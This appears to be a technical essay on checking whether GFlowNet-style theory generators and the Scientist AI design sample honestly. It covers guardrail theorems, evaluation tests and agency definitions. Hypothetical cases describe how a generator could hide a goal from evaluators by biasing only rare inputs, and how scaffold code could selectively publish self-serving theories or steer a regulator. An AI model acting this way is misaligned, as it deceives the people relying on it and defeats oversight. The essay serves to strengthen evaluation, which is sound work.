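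A second dataset allows a better check because earlier researchers had calculated the exact posterior probability of each arrow for it. It has 5,400 measurements from nine conditions, including six experiments that disturbed the cells. Ranking the arrows by their exact probabilities scored 0.816, compared with 0.700 for DAG-GFlowNet and 0.665 for MC³. If DAG-GFlowNet used the same prior and likelihood as the exact calculation, an accurate sampler would also have scored 0.816, so the generator was some way off the posterior. Its lead over chance was more than a third smaller than that of the exact ranking.

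Deleu and colleagues suggest this happens because the posterior becomes sharply peaked with more data. Adding a single arrow can then change the score enormously, and a network has trouble learning such jumps. This is awkward for a scientific tool, because the target gets harder to learn as scientists collect more data. Shrinking the scores would make training easier, but it would also change the target, as a reward exponent below 1 does. With 50 variables their results varied more, which they attribute partly to a network that had not fitted its objective well.

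Two later papers extend the method. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) trains a single GFlowNet to sample the graph together with the strengths of its effects. Each evaluation of the reward may have to go through the entire dataset, so *Embarrassingly Parallel GFlowNets* (da Silva, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between several GFlowNets and combines the results. This is possible because the likelihoods of independent datasets multiply.

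### A language model that samples its reasoning

Most scientific theories are not graphs over a fixed set of variables, and a generator that writes them in words would probably start from a language model. In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to sample hidden reasoning. In one task, the question is whether a film review is subjective, the answer is "subjective", and the hidden reasoning is a sentence explaining why, for example that the review expresses personal feelings. The posterior gives the probability of each possible explanation, given the question and the answer.

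The reward for an explanation is the probability that the original language model assigns to the question, explanation and answer together. The researchers used a version of sub-trajectory balance to train a copy of the model to write explanations with probability proportional to this reward. At test time, the copy writes ten explanations from the question alone, the original model answers after each one, and the majority answer becomes the final answer.

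They first tried a task with a known target distribution, asking GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, for a random integer between 0 and 100. Its answers were far from uniform, with a KL divergence of 3.37 from the target. GFlowNet training reduced this to 0.0000975. PPO training got the model to give valid numbers but left the distribution skewed, because all valid numbers earn the same reward and PPO's objective therefore doesn't favor a uniform distribution over them.

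The other tasks measured accuracy. In the arithmetic task, the model could use a calculator that handled two numbers at a time, and it trained only on sums with three or four numbers.

| Task | Supervised training | PPO | GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 10 training examples | 64.3% | – | 71.4% |
| Film reviews, 20 training examples | 69.1% | – | 81.1% |
| Film reviews, 50 training examples | 89.7% | – | 87.7% |
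| Arithmetic, 3 numbers | 72.1% | 30.6% | 95.2% |
| Arithmetic, 4 numbers | 19.6% | 13.7% | 75.4% |
| Arithmetic, 5 numbers | 12.8% | 5.6% | 40.7% |

The GFlowNet helped most when there were few examples or the sums were longer than those in training. PPO found sequences that the reward model scored highly but that used the calculator incorrectly. These tables show that the sampled reasoning is useful, but not that it follows the posterior. Only the random-number test compares samples with a known distribution, and it has about a hundred possible outcomes.

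The posterior is also the language model's own, so an accurate sampler will often propose a false explanation if the model gives it a high probability. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves inference but does not change the model's knowledge, including its hallucinations.

Both systems are several years old, and six billion parameters is small for a language model today. Research on accuracy from 2025 and 2026 mostly uses small sets, short sequences and similar problems, where results can be compared with an exact answer. It doesn't settle how accurately a large language model would sample theories.

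### Comparing a theory's probability with its reward

An evaluator who can only collect proposals has to check the generator by counting them. Suppose the four-theory generator proposes "both" 430 times in 1,000 samples. A perfect generator would do so 400 times on average, with a standard error of √(1000 × 0.4 × 0.6), or 15.5, so the excess is 1.9 standard errors. A perfect generator would be at least this far off about one time in twenty. The same proportion over 10,000 samples would be 6.1 standard errors too high, which chance would not plausibly explain.

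Counting is useless when there are so many theories that the same one rarely appears twice. With access to the network's probabilities, an evaluator can instead check one theory at a time:

1. Take the theory apart with the backward policy, which gives one route for building it.
2. Calculate the probability that the generator would follow this route.
3. Divide by the probability that the backward policy would choose this route.
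4. Repeat with other routes and average the results.

The average converges on the theory's sampling probability, provided the backward policy can choose every route that the generator uses. For the generator that proposes "both" 40% of the time but always adds A first, an even backward policy gives 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the route through A and 0 for the route through B. These average to 0.4, the correct probability, but either route alone would give a badly wrong answer. Text written from left to right has only one route, so for a language model that route gives the exact probability.

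The evaluator then divides each theory's probability by its reward. For a perfect generator, the result is 1/Z for every theory, so the evaluator can check that the results are equal without knowing Z in advance. For the untrained generator, which picks evenly among its options, the results are 0.333 for the empty theory ("neither"), 0.083 for A, 0.056 for B and 0.083 for "both", so the empty theory appears far too often. Checking only A and "both" would not have revealed this, because the generator proposes those two in the right ratio.

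da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, turn this comparison into a single score, flow consistency in sub-graphs (FCS). They pick a small batch of objects, rescale the generator's probabilities and the rewards so that each add up to 1 within the batch, and measure the total variation distance between them, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. FCS is the average over many batches. For the untrained generator, the average over all six pairs of theories is 0.21, and the true distance over all four theories is 0.23. In their experiments, the rank correlation between FCS and the true distance was 0.99 for sets and 0.90 for sequences, and FCS was up to a thousand times faster to compute.

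Some of the usual measures are much worse. One popular score divides the average reward of the generator's samples by the average that a perfect sampler would get, and caps the result at 100%. A generator that always proposes "both" has an average reward of 4, compared with 3 for the posterior sampler, so it scores 100%. da Silva and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks. They trained two variants of the GFlowNet without forcing the flow into each finished object to equal its reward, so the variants sample from the wrong distribution even when their loss is zero. On generating sets, both variants scored 100%, while a correctly trained GFlowNet scored 93.7%. The variants also found more high-reward objects. The researchers suspect that some published experiments contained this mistake, which the scores then in use would not have revealed.

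### Theories the generator never proposes

If the evaluator takes the theories from the generator's own samples, none of these checks can detect theories the generator never proposes. Suppose a generator never proposes B, and proposes "neither" with probability 1/7, A with 2/7 and "both" with 4/7. Each probability is the theory's reward divided by 7, so the comparison gives a perfect result for every theory the generator proposes, and so does FCS.

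The training loss can also fail to reveal the error, as it did for the generator trained only on routes to "both". Suppose the generator first stops with probability 1/7, adds A with probability 4/7, or adds B with probability 2/7. From A it stops or adds B with equal probability, and from B it always adds A. With an even backward policy and Z set to 7, trajectory balance holds exactly on every route the generator takes, so the loss on those routes is zero even though the generator regularly passes through "B" and never stops there.

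One way to expose the omission is to score B directly. Its reward is 3 but its sampling probability is zero, so the two don't match. Another way is to compare the generator's total, 7, with the true total, 10. The generator's total is too small because leaving out a theory can only lower the value at the start. By the earlier identity, that value is log 10 minus the KL divergence of the generator's distribution from the target, so it is log 10 − log(10/7) = log 7.

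In practice nobody knows the true total, P(data). But rewards are never negative, so the total reward of any set of distinct theories is a lower bound on it. An evaluator can collect theories from textbooks, an MCMC run and a second generator trained with different exploration, and add their rewards to those of the generator's proposals. If the sum exceeds 7, the generator has missed something. MCMC may have missed the same theory if nothing plausible lies near it.

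An evaluator can also use simulated data to check a generator that accepts new datasets. The evaluator draws a theory from the prior, simulates data from it, and checks whether the generator ever proposes that theory for those data. With the prior weights of the four-theory example, B would be the true theory in 2 trials out of 9, so the evaluator would soon notice that the generator omits it. The evaluator doesn't have to think of B beforehand, because the theories are drawn from the prior. The method is poor at finding omitted theories with tiny prior probability, which include all long, complicated theories when the prior halves with every extra bit.

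da Silva, Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets*, produced this failure deliberately. Their generator builds sets of a fixed size by choosing elements from a list, and the log of a set's reward is the sum of its elements' scores. During training, they never allowed the generator to choose the first element. This excludes fewer sets than one might expect. If the sets have 3 elements out of 32, for example, 29/32 or about 91% of them don't contain the first element anyway. In their experiment, training covered 90.6% of the possible sets, and the generator still failed to learn the right distribution. Ordinary training with occasional random steps succeeded.

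The generator had no information about the first element's score, so it had no basis for judging any set that contained it. A theory generator whose training never includes a particular cause would have the same problem with every theory that involves it. Even 90% coverage can leave a serious gap if the missing 10% has something in common.

A milder form of the error can occur even when no step is forbidden. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) describes a generator that takes occasional random steps during training. It may draw too many samples from a region it already represents well while misrepresenting other regions of high probability. An evaluator who collects enough samples might still see the neglected theories, but in the wrong proportions.

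### What a network can learn about theories it has not seen

No generator of useful size visits more than a small share of its theories in training, so its accuracy on the rest depends on generalization. Atanackovic and Bengio (2024), in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, studied this on all graphs of up to seven nodes, with each node in one of two colours. There are 72,296 such states, few enough to calculate the generator's exact distribution in about ten seconds. They hid some graphs of at least six nodes from training, along with everything the generator could build from them, so the hidden states formed whole regions instead of scattered points.

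They also trained networks to predict flows after shuffling the rewards at random among the states, to test whether networks learn a pattern or only memorize. A network that relies on patterns should learn the shuffled version more slowly. They conclude that flows have an underlying structure that helps networks generalize. GFlowNets were sensitive to training on fixed data or on routes from another source, although the reward a network implicitly learns was robust to these changes. This complicates the case for off-policy training, which in theory leaves the target unchanged.

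A statistical guarantee is sometimes possible. In their work on generalization, da Silva and colleagues trained generators on 30,000 independent routes and proved the first upper limits on the FCS error well below its maximum of 1. Their theory also indicates that guarantees are harder to obtain when routes are longer and the target is more sharply peaked, which fits the trouble DAG-GFlowNet had with large datasets. But the guarantee applies to routes drawn from the same source as the training routes. If that source never adds cause B, the guarantee can hold while the generator misses every theory that contains B.

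Longer training does not remove some errors. Many GFlowNets that build graphs use a graph neural network, which describes each node by its surroundings. These networks cannot distinguish certain steps that lead to different graphs, so they give those steps equal probability. In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva and colleagues trained a network to choose between two graphs with rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. It proposed each half the time and never improved. When they also gave the network a description of the graph each step would produce, it learned the right proportions. DAG-GFlowNet represents each variable separately, so it can tell its variables apart.

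The claim that more computing power brings a generator closer to the single optimum of its objective assumes that the network can represent that optimum. In the 0.1 and 0.9 case, the graph network would fail even with unlimited computing power, and the remedy was to change its inputs.

### Whether an error is a sign of a goal

When a generator departs from its target, it is most likely inaccurate. The errors in these experiments come from too little coverage, sharply peaked targets or networks that cannot distinguish two steps, and none of these involves favouring a theory for its effects. But a goal could produce the same sampling frequencies. For example, entropy-regularized RL without the route correction proposes "both" 8 times out of 14, and so does a correctly trained GFlowNet whose developers multiplied each reward by the number of follow-up experiments.

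Both generators fail when the evaluator compares them with prior times likelihood, which gives the theories rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. When the evaluator instead compares each generator with the reward in its own training code, the one that counts routes fails again, because its code also gives 1, 2, 3 and 4. The one trained on follow-up experiments passes perfectly, because its code gives 1, 2, 3 and 8. An evaluator who relied only on the developers' reward function would therefore approve the more worrying generator, so it is safer to also recompute the reward from the prior and the data.

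If the reward is right and the generator still samples theories out of proportion to it, retraining from different random starting values helps to narrow down the cause. Errors from unfinished training should vary between runs. An error that favours the same theory in every run points to something the runs share, such as the network design or the choice of training routes, but it is not evidence that the generator has a goal.

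A better test would change the expected consequences while holding the evidence fixed. Suppose the generator reads a description of the dataset, and the evaluator adds a sentence saying that a laboratory will test whichever theory the generator proposes. If the sentence has no bearing on which causes produced the data, the posterior stays the same, so a generator that now proposes "both" more often is responding to something other than the evidence. It may favour theories that lead to experiments, or, if it is a language model, it may have learned an accidental association between laboratories and complicated theories. Varying the promised consequence would help distinguish these explanations.

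Passing the check is strong evidence for the inputs the evaluator used, because if the generator's probabilities equal the posterior for every theory, no preference can affect how often it proposes one. But the probabilities have to match for each input, not just on average. If a generator proposes "both" 60% of the time to one laboratory and 20% to another, and the two send equal numbers of requests, an evaluator who pools them will see the correct 40%.

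The same applies to datasets. If a generator departs from the posterior on only one dataset in 10,000, an evaluator who checks 1,000 random datasets has a 90% chance of missing it. Random checks are a sensible way to estimate ordinary inaccuracy, but an evaluator looking for a hidden goal would do better to choose the datasets on which a wrong theory would have the largest consequences.

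## Examining the system the generator is placed in

A generator can match the posterior on every dataset and still be part of a program that misleads people. Suppose A and B are two chemicals that a company sells, and the four theories state which of them cause an illness. One program runs the generator 1,000 times and prints how often each theory came up, so readers learn that there is about a 10% chance that neither chemical causes the illness. The company's program runs the same generator 20 times for each report and publishes only the theory that would cost the company least. It publishes "neither" whenever it comes up at least once, which happens in 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, of reports. With 50 runs per report, the figure is 99.5%.

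Both programs use the same network with the same probabilities, so the network passes every check described so far. The preference for cheap theories comes from a line of ordinary code that compares costs. Code that calls a model repeatedly and determines how its outputs are used is called a scaffold, and an evaluator has to read it as carefully as the training code.

### What to look for in the scaffold

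An evaluator should find out who or what picks among the outputs. Picking one output out of 20 can make a theory at most 20 times as likely to appear, so a theory that the generator proposes once in a million runs could appear in at most one report in 50,000. Within that limit, whoever writes the picking rule can make it favour any theory. If the program logs the theories it discards, the evaluator can compare how often a theory is proposed with how often it is published. Here the generator proposed "neither" 10% of the time and the company published it 88% of the time.

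Some scaffolds feed the generator's outputs back in as inputs. Suppose the program adds each proposed theory to the generator's data, and the generator treats it as evidence that doubles the theory's odds. If the first three proposals are all "both", that theory's probability rises from 40% to 84%. If they are all B alone, its probability rises from 30% to 77%. The program can therefore settle on a theory without any new data, and different runs can settle on different theories. This feedback is a fault and not yet a goal, but it makes the program's behaviour persist from one call to the next, which is also necessary for pursuing a goal over several calls.

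Memory between calls also lets a program learn while the network stays frozen. Suppose a scaffold records how many follow-up orders each theory brings in. It usually publishes the theory with the highest average and sometimes tries another at random. This is a simple form of RL, with the outside world as its environment. The scaffold selects outputs for their effects on the world, even if the generator's training was perfectly consequence-invariant.

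Tools determine how much a program can do before a person intervenes. If it can order laboratory tests, for example, it doesn't have to wait for a reader to act on its theories. But tools, memory and feedback together don't necessarily give a program a goal. It could use all three without favouring any particular result, by ordering tests on a fixed schedule, recording every result and updating the posterior each time. It would become worrying if it chose tests, or decided which results to record, based on the conclusion someone wanted.

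### The 2025 design keeps no memory

In the 2025 version of Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues made the inference machine stateless, so it keeps no record of earlier questions. This means it cannot follow a plan across many questions unless something outside it stores the steps.

The designers warned that repeated calls combined with outside code could supply what the inference machine lacks and turn it into an agent. Suppose a program asks the machine which available action would be most likely to persuade a regulator that neither chemical is harmful. The program carries out that action, includes a description of the result in its next question, and repeats the process. Even if every answer is accurate and the machine has no preference about what the regulator believes, the program pursues a goal, because its questions contain the goal and it acts on the answers.

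Some of the 2025 safeguards address a different risk, that the system's own predictions could influence events. Bengio and colleagues propose asking for predictions about an imagined world in which Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no effect. Swaying voters could not make an election forecast more accurate under that assumption. Bengio and colleagues would also use another instance of the system to withhold predictions whose influence would breach ethical guidelines. Neither measure stops a scaffold from using honest forecasts to plan unless the second instance also examines what the scaffold is doing.

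Scientist AI is meant to be used inside some agentic systems. One of its three intended uses is as a guardrail, which estimates the probability that an AI agent's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The other two are helping human scientists and helping researchers build more capable AI safely. Finding it in an agentic system as a guardrail therefore doesn't show that the design has failed.

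### Checking the generator instead of restraining it

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues make a weaker claim about the generator in *The Scientist AI*, a later white paper from LawZero, the organisation building the system. They divide the system into an estimator, which gives probabilities, and a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments. Only the estimator has to be neutral, and it must approve anything the generator does. They write that "we need not hold this generation component to the same high safety standards", and accept that it may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments.

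The 2025 paper presented the whole system, including the theory generator, as non-agentic. The white paper still describes the complete system as incapable of pursuing its own goals, but its argument for the generator is that something trustworthy checks it. The white paper is therefore not enough to show that a particular generator has no goals.

Fornasiere and colleagues compare the arrangement to proof systems in computer science, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover. The comparison works well for mathematics, where a faulty proof fails the check no matter who wrote it. It is weaker for scientific theories, because an estimator that has to judge a theory on incomplete evidence can give it the wrong probability.

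Checking each statement also doesn't cover which statements the generator shows. In the chemicals example, it is accurate to say that A contributes to the illness with probability 60%, that B acts alone with probability 30%, and that neither is to blame with probability 10%. A generator that shows readers only the 10% statement would still pass any test of accuracy. To detect this, someone has to query the estimator about the effect of the selection, for example how likely a reader is to conclude that the chemicals are safe.

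In the 2025 plan, a separate generator proposed informative experiments for people to run. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, the white paper's system averages over them instead of looking for an experiment to tell them apart. Because it doesn't propose experiments, it has less influence on the world and is less useful to a laboratory.

Its safeguards for public use would limit users to asking for facts. They could not ask how an expert or other agent would behave, since a factual question about what a skilled chemist would do next can yield instructions. Fornasiere and colleagues expect another instance of the system to filter out such questions. The restriction would also block part of the regulator loop described above, because predicting what persuades a regulator means predicting how an agent will behave.

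### Explainer, Predictor, Scaffold and Guardrail

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues give the parts new names and more exact roles. The Explainer proposes statements that might help answer a question. The Predictor assigns probabilities to them. The Scaffold is the code that calls the Predictor and other tools and decides what to release. The Guardrail is a Predictor that estimates the risk of each release.

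Suppose the question is whether chemical A contributes to the illness, and the Explainer proposes the statement "B contributes". The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.7, then answers the original question twice. The correct answer is 4/7 if the statement is true and 2/3 if it is false. Weighting these answers gives 0.7 × 4/7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.6, the posterior probability that A contributes. A real system samples truth values from the Predictor and averages the results, since there are too many combinations to list.

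If the Predictor is exact, the laws of probability guarantee that any other statement would also have led to 0.6, so the Explainer cannot change the final answer, however it chooses statements. If the Predictor is inexact, the choice can matter. For example, if it wrongly answers 0.8 instead of 4/7 when it assumes that B contributes, the average rises to 0.76. An Explainer that tended to pick statements on which the Predictor errs in one direction would push the answers that way. Training should counteract this, because the loss reaches zero only when the Predictor agrees with the posterior on every question, and it cannot do so while the same question gets answers of both 0.6 and 0.76.

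When a question involves somebody's claim, the paper requires the Explainer to propose that claim as a separate statement that may be true or false. If a company reports that A is harmless, for example, the Explainer must propose "A is harmless", so that the system doesn't treat the company's claim as fact.

Bengio and colleagues do not specify how they would train the Explainer. They call it a learned proposal model, which amortizes the search for helpful statements, and compare its output to the reasoning steps of language models. Their examples of such reasoning include the GFlowNet that Hu and colleagues trained on language-model explanations, but they do not state that the Explainer is a GFlowNet. It need not be one, because its role differs from that of the 2025 generator. How often that generator sampled a theory represented the theory's probability, so it had to sample theories in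 the right proportions. In the 2026 design, the probabilities come from the Predictor, so an Explainer could propose "A contributes" and "B contributes" equally often without harm, although their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7.

An evaluator therefore has to find out how the developers trained the particular Explainer. If its reward is how much its statements improve the Predictor's accuracy on a fixed dataset, training credits it only for effects inside the computer. If its reward is how convincing users find its explanations, training favours persuasive explanations, whatever the Predictor's own objective is.

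The Scaffold may use tools such as search engines, databases and simulations, but only to reduce error on the current question. The Predictor may use the results only as information to condition on. Documents the Scaffold imports must first go through a step that labels each claim with its source. If developers train a component to choose the tool calls, they should score it by the Predictor's training objective, not by its effects on the world.

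Bengio and colleagues also require every choice the Scaffold makes to follow explicit, audited criteria. Some choices are unavoidable. Suppose the system has to forecast whether a laboratory will run test A next year, and the laboratory reads the forecast. If the published probability is below 50%, the laboratory loses interest and the true probability is 10%; otherwise it is 60%. Both 10% and 60% would be correct once published, so the Scaffold's choice between them affects whether the test takes place. The 2026 paper would allow it to release the one with the lower predicted risk of harm. The white paper suggests picking the forecast that commits the least about the future. Here that may be 60%, which is closer to an even chance, so the rule would make the test more likely even though it ignores consequences.

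The 2026 paper states that a Scaffold can make the whole system agentic even if the Predictor is not, for instance by combining the Guardrail with an untrusted agent. It also assigns any agency the system needs, including for creative thought, to the Scaffold, where people can audit it. The designers once claimed that every part lacks agency. They now claim this only of the Predictor, which they say keeps the rest in check.

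### The theorem on dangerous Predictors

The main safety result concerns what happens if training produces an imperfect Predictor. In Bengio and colleagues' setup, the designers choose a harmful event H, and the Guardrail withholds any answer that would raise the log-odds of H by at least a threshold α, compared with saying nothing. The log-odds of an event with probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For example, an answer that raises the probability of H from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by 0.70, so a Guardrail with α = 0.5 would withhold it.

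A Predictor is dangerous if, even with this Guardrail in place, deploying it raises the log-odds of H over the whole deployment by more than a second limit, A_safe. The theorem bounds the probability that training produces such a Predictor:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The two factors are defined by sorting Predictors into loss bands, which are groups with nearly the same training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network starts with random weights. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases the share of dangerous Predictors within a band.

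For example, suppose that at random initialization the share of dangerous Predictors is one in a million in one band and four in a million in another, so R_shell is four in a million. If training multiplies these shares by at most 100, they become at most 1 and 4 in 10,000. However training divides probability between the bands, the overall probability of a dangerous Predictor is a weighted average of the two shares, so it cannot exceed 4 in 10,000. The general proof uses the same argument. The bound holds at every step of training, so it also applies if developers stop early.

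The strength of the result depends on C_bad and R_shell. In this example, a C_bad of 250,000 would raise the bound to 1, which rules nothing out. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly, but they give informal reasons for expecting both to be small. C_bad should be small because the Predictor's training gives no signal about the consequences of its answers, so it does not directly favor dangerous Predictors. R_shell should be small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes.

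They illustrate the second reason with a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose severe harm would require it to misjudge 100 critical turns for each of 100 users, and 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given one of these mistakes. If the mistakes were independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The researchers call this calculation a heuristic and note that the theorem does not assume independence.

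Independence is a poor assumption for neural networks, though, because a network uses the same weights for every conversation. A Predictor that misreads one common phrase as a joke may make the same mistake in all 10,000 turns. If 1% of Predictors misread the phrase, about 1% are dangerous. According to an appendix to the paper, sparsity weakens when harmful errors lie along directions in which the network can vary with little change in its loss. The safety case depends more on how common such shared errors are, which is an empirical question, than on the algebra.

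Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it. The search is also difficult because R_shell includes random networks that already have a low loss, which are so rare that ordinary sampling would not find them. They point to methods from statistical physics that might find these networks.

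The same paper gives a simpler argument that doesn't need C_bad to be small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the guarded system approaches the one that a perfect Predictor would give. The argument assumes that the system with a perfect Predictor is safe over a whole deployment, which the rule for single answers does not ensure. For example, ten answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.4 would all pass a threshold of 0.5, but if the increases added up, the probability of harm would rise from 1% to 36%. Bengio and colleagues list safety over a deployment as a separate assumption that someone must check.

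The theorem also defines harm by the posterior, not the truth. If the dataset contains no sign that a chemical is poisonous, a Predictor that rates it safe does not count as dangerous. The theorem does not cover misuse by people, manipulated questions, groups of interacting Predictors, or agentic Scaffolds built on the Predictor. The regulator loop would therefore need its own safety argument.

### How far the theorem reaches the Explainer

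The theorem partly covers the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues use the symbol Q both for the Predictor's direct answer and for the average over the Explainer's statements. If Q includes the average, a biased Explainer that pushed the published probabilities towards harm would make the Explainer and Predictor together a dangerous Predictor, and the bound would apply to them. But the bound would then need a C_bad for the joint training of both parts, and the argument for a small C_bad relies on knowing that no training signal depends on consequences. Nobody can verify that without a stated objective for the Explainer.

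The system can return the Explainer's proposed statements to the user along with the probability, as an explanation. In the theorem, however, an output is either a number or a refusal to give one, and the Guardrail compares the effect of releasing the number with the effect of withholding it. This comparison does not cover a statement that persuades a reader through its wording or timing. Likewise, if a laboratory uses the Explainer as a theory generator and reads its proposals, the theorem covers the probabilities attached to them but not the proposals themselves.

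The designers also expect that if the Predictor's reasoning involved a goal the system could put into words, the goal should appear in the Explainer's statements, where auditors could read it. They concede that some internal knowledge may never appear in the statements. An evaluator could close part of this gap by making the Guardrail score the text as well as the number, for example by estimating how much the probability of H changes if a given explanation goes to a given reader.

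### Flow-trained systems that act

Researchers have also used flow-based training to build systems that are meant to act. Expected flow networks, which Jiralerspong and others introduced in 2023, extend GFlowNets to settings where chance or an opponent determines part of what happens. On its own turns, the network sends flow to its options as a GFlowNet does. Where chance or an opponent moves, the flow is the average over the possible moves, weighted by their probabilities, rather than the sum.

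Suppose move A allows an opponent two equally likely replies, which lead to rewards of 2 and 4, while move B always leads to a reward of 1. The expected flows are 3 and 1, so the network plays A 75% of the time. In the two-player version, both sides learn by playing against each other, and each treats the other as its environment. The researchers reported that their Connect-4 player found more than 80% of optimal moves and beat AlphaZero in tournaments.

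The Connect-4 player's flows forecast an opponent's moves, unlike a theory generator's flows, and its reward depends on who wins. It uses the same kind of flow calculation as a theory generator to pursue an outcome that the opponent is trying to prevent. Reward matching only makes it pursue that outcome less single-mindedly than a player that always picks its highest-rated move.

*SkillFlow* applies flow-based training to a system with memory and tools. The Supervisor, a language model with nine billion parameters, directs a second model, the executor, whose weights stay fixed. At each step the Supervisor writes out its reasoning, then retrieves a stored tip, gives the executor an instruction or accepts the current answer. The executor's response is added to a record, which the Supervisor reads before its next step. The reward measures how well the system completed the task, so training credits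 actions according to the outcomes they led to.

The system also changes its own library of tips. Once the result is known, an additional network estimates how likely each action was. The system compares this estimate with the probability the Supervisor gave the action earlier to find where the two differ. When the training loss stops falling, the system uses these comparisons to keep, refine or delete tips and to write new ones.

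The researchers tested the system on 14 benchmarks. In one comparison, they kept the set-up and replaced the flow-based loss with GRPO, a common reward-maximizing RL method for language models:

| Task | Untrained model | GRPO | SkillFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 46.7% | 53.3% | 70.0% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 32.0% | 82.0% | 93.8% |
| Household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld) | 48.3% | 82.8% | 96.1% |
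| Repairing software (SWE-bench) | 17.2% | 40.6% | 52.3% |
| Simulated science tasks (ScienceWorld) | 25.8% | 39.1% | 57.8% |

The best rival method was closer to SkillFlow, with 63.3% on the mathematics problems and 92.2% on the household tasks. The mathematics scores move in steps of 3.33 points, which suggests 30 problems, so SkillFlow's lead there would be two problems. The main results include a margin of error for the other methods but not for SkillFlow. Its gains over GRPO are still large and consistent enough to show that a flow-based loss can train a capable agent.

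It is less clear that training with this loss makes the Supervisor sample runs in proportion to their reward. Each record in SkillFlow extends exactly one earlier record, so a standard backward policy would have a probability of 1 at every step. SkillFlow uses the hindsight network's probabilities instead. When the loss is zero, the probability of a run is therefore proportional to its reward times these probabilities, not to its reward alone. Suppose two single-step runs have rewards of 1 and 3, and the hindsight network gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Both products are 0.9, so at zero loss the Supervisor would choose the two runs equally often. For simplicity, this example uses a reward exponent of 1 and leaves out SkillFlow's averaging over the words in each action. A system can thus have a loss modelled on trajectory balance without sampling in proportion to reward, the property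 that defines a GFlowNet.

FlowRL trains language models to reason through mathematics and programming problems. The model learns to match a target distribution built from the rewards for possible solutions, with a learned total that serves as Z. FlowRL reported average improvements of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO on mathematics benchmarks. The trained model produces only text, as a theory generator does. But developers could put it inside a scaffold like SkillFlow's, where it would contribute to actions without any change to its weights.

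### What the label "GFlowNet" guarantees

The same family of training methods produced systems with very different roles:

| System | What it samples | What raises the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Theory generator on a fixed dataset | A theory | A short theory that fits existing data |
| FlowRL | A piece of reasoning | A correct solution |
| Connect-4 player | A move | Winning against an opponent |
| SkillFlow | A sequence of actions | Completing a task |

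If developers tell an evaluator that they trained a generator as a GFlowNet, the evaluator can infer that finished objects should appear in proportion to the score in the training code, provided the loss is a true balance loss, the network can represent the solution, and training covered all the routes. The evaluator cannot tell from the label what the objects are, whether the score depends on effects in the world, or what a scaffold does with the samples. The label also implies no limit on capability, as the Connect-4 and SkillFlow results show.

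The scaffold is also the easiest part to change. The company in the chemicals example could switch from printing frequencies to publishing the cheapest of 20 theories by editing a few lines, without retraining anything. An assessment of the network alone would still be accurate after the edit, but would no longer describe the system people use. Evaluators therefore need to record which version of the scaffold they examined, which tools it could reach and what it stored, and to examine it again whenever the developers change it.

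## Applying definitions of an agent

Evaluators who agree about a generator's objective, reward, network and scaffold may still disagree about whether it is an agent, because they define "agent" differently. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, treats agency as a matter of degree and describes precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as still needed. Four existing definitions are precise enough to apply to the four-theory generator.

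### Why building in steps settles nothing

Each step of a GFlowNet is formally an action, but that alone is a weak reason to call the generator an agent. A text model can be described the same way, with the text so far as its state and the next word as its action. By this standard every text model would be an agent, including one that has only learned to predict human writing, a kind of model that Bengio and colleagues classed in 2025 as not goal-directed.

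The steps can also be removed without changing how often each theory is proposed. Someone could replace the four-theory generator with a ten-sided die and read a 1 as "neither", a 2 or 3 as A, a 4, 5 or 6 as B, and anything higher as "both". Conversely, a bidder who submits one sealed bid takes only one step but clearly wants something.

### Beliefs, preferences and choice

Economists and computer scientists mostly take their definition of an agent from decision theory. In Bengio and colleagues' 2025 version, an agent is an entity that can make choices. It is rational if it acts as though it has beliefs (probabilities) and preferences (utilities, or numbers assigned to outcomes), and takes the action with the highest expected utility. They add that real actors maximize only approximately and should still count.

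If the utility of proposing a theory is its reward, a rational agent would always propose "both". The posterior sampler proposes "neither", the worst theory, 10% of the time, which is the frequency training aims for. An expected-utility maximizer would randomize only between options that tie for best. A generator that gives all four theories some probability is therefore rational only if it is indifferent between them, in which case any other policy would be equally rational.

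The definition can be made to fit by treating the whole distribution as a single choice. This works better than adding the entropy bonus to the utility, because the bonus depends on how probable a choice was, whereas a classical utility depends only on the outcome. For example, a forecaster might report a probability for each theory and be scored by the log of the probability given to the true one. If the forecaster believes the posterior, reporting it gives the best expected score, −1.28, compared with −1.39 for giving each theory 25%. On this reading the generator acts as though it preferred accuracy, but the training process picks the distribution, and the finished generator only draws from it.

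The definition is more useful if one asks whether beliefs and preferences can vary separately. Developers could train the information-gain generator to propose the least informative tests without changing its distribution over theories, so it has something like a preference in addition to its beliefs. In the theory generator, prior times likelihood serves as both belief and preference. Changing that product changes which theories the generator presents as probable, so developers have no separate preference to alter.

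### Three pillars and a broken symmetry

Bengio and colleagues prefer a definition with three parts, each a matter of degree:

- Affordances are the actions open to a system and its freedom to change the world through them.
- Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment. Two outcomes start out on an equal footing, and a goal-directed system breaks that symmetry by favouring one of them.
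- Intelligence covers knowledge, learning, memory and reasoning.

A system is agentic if it has all three. They claim that the dangers they describe also need all three, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control.

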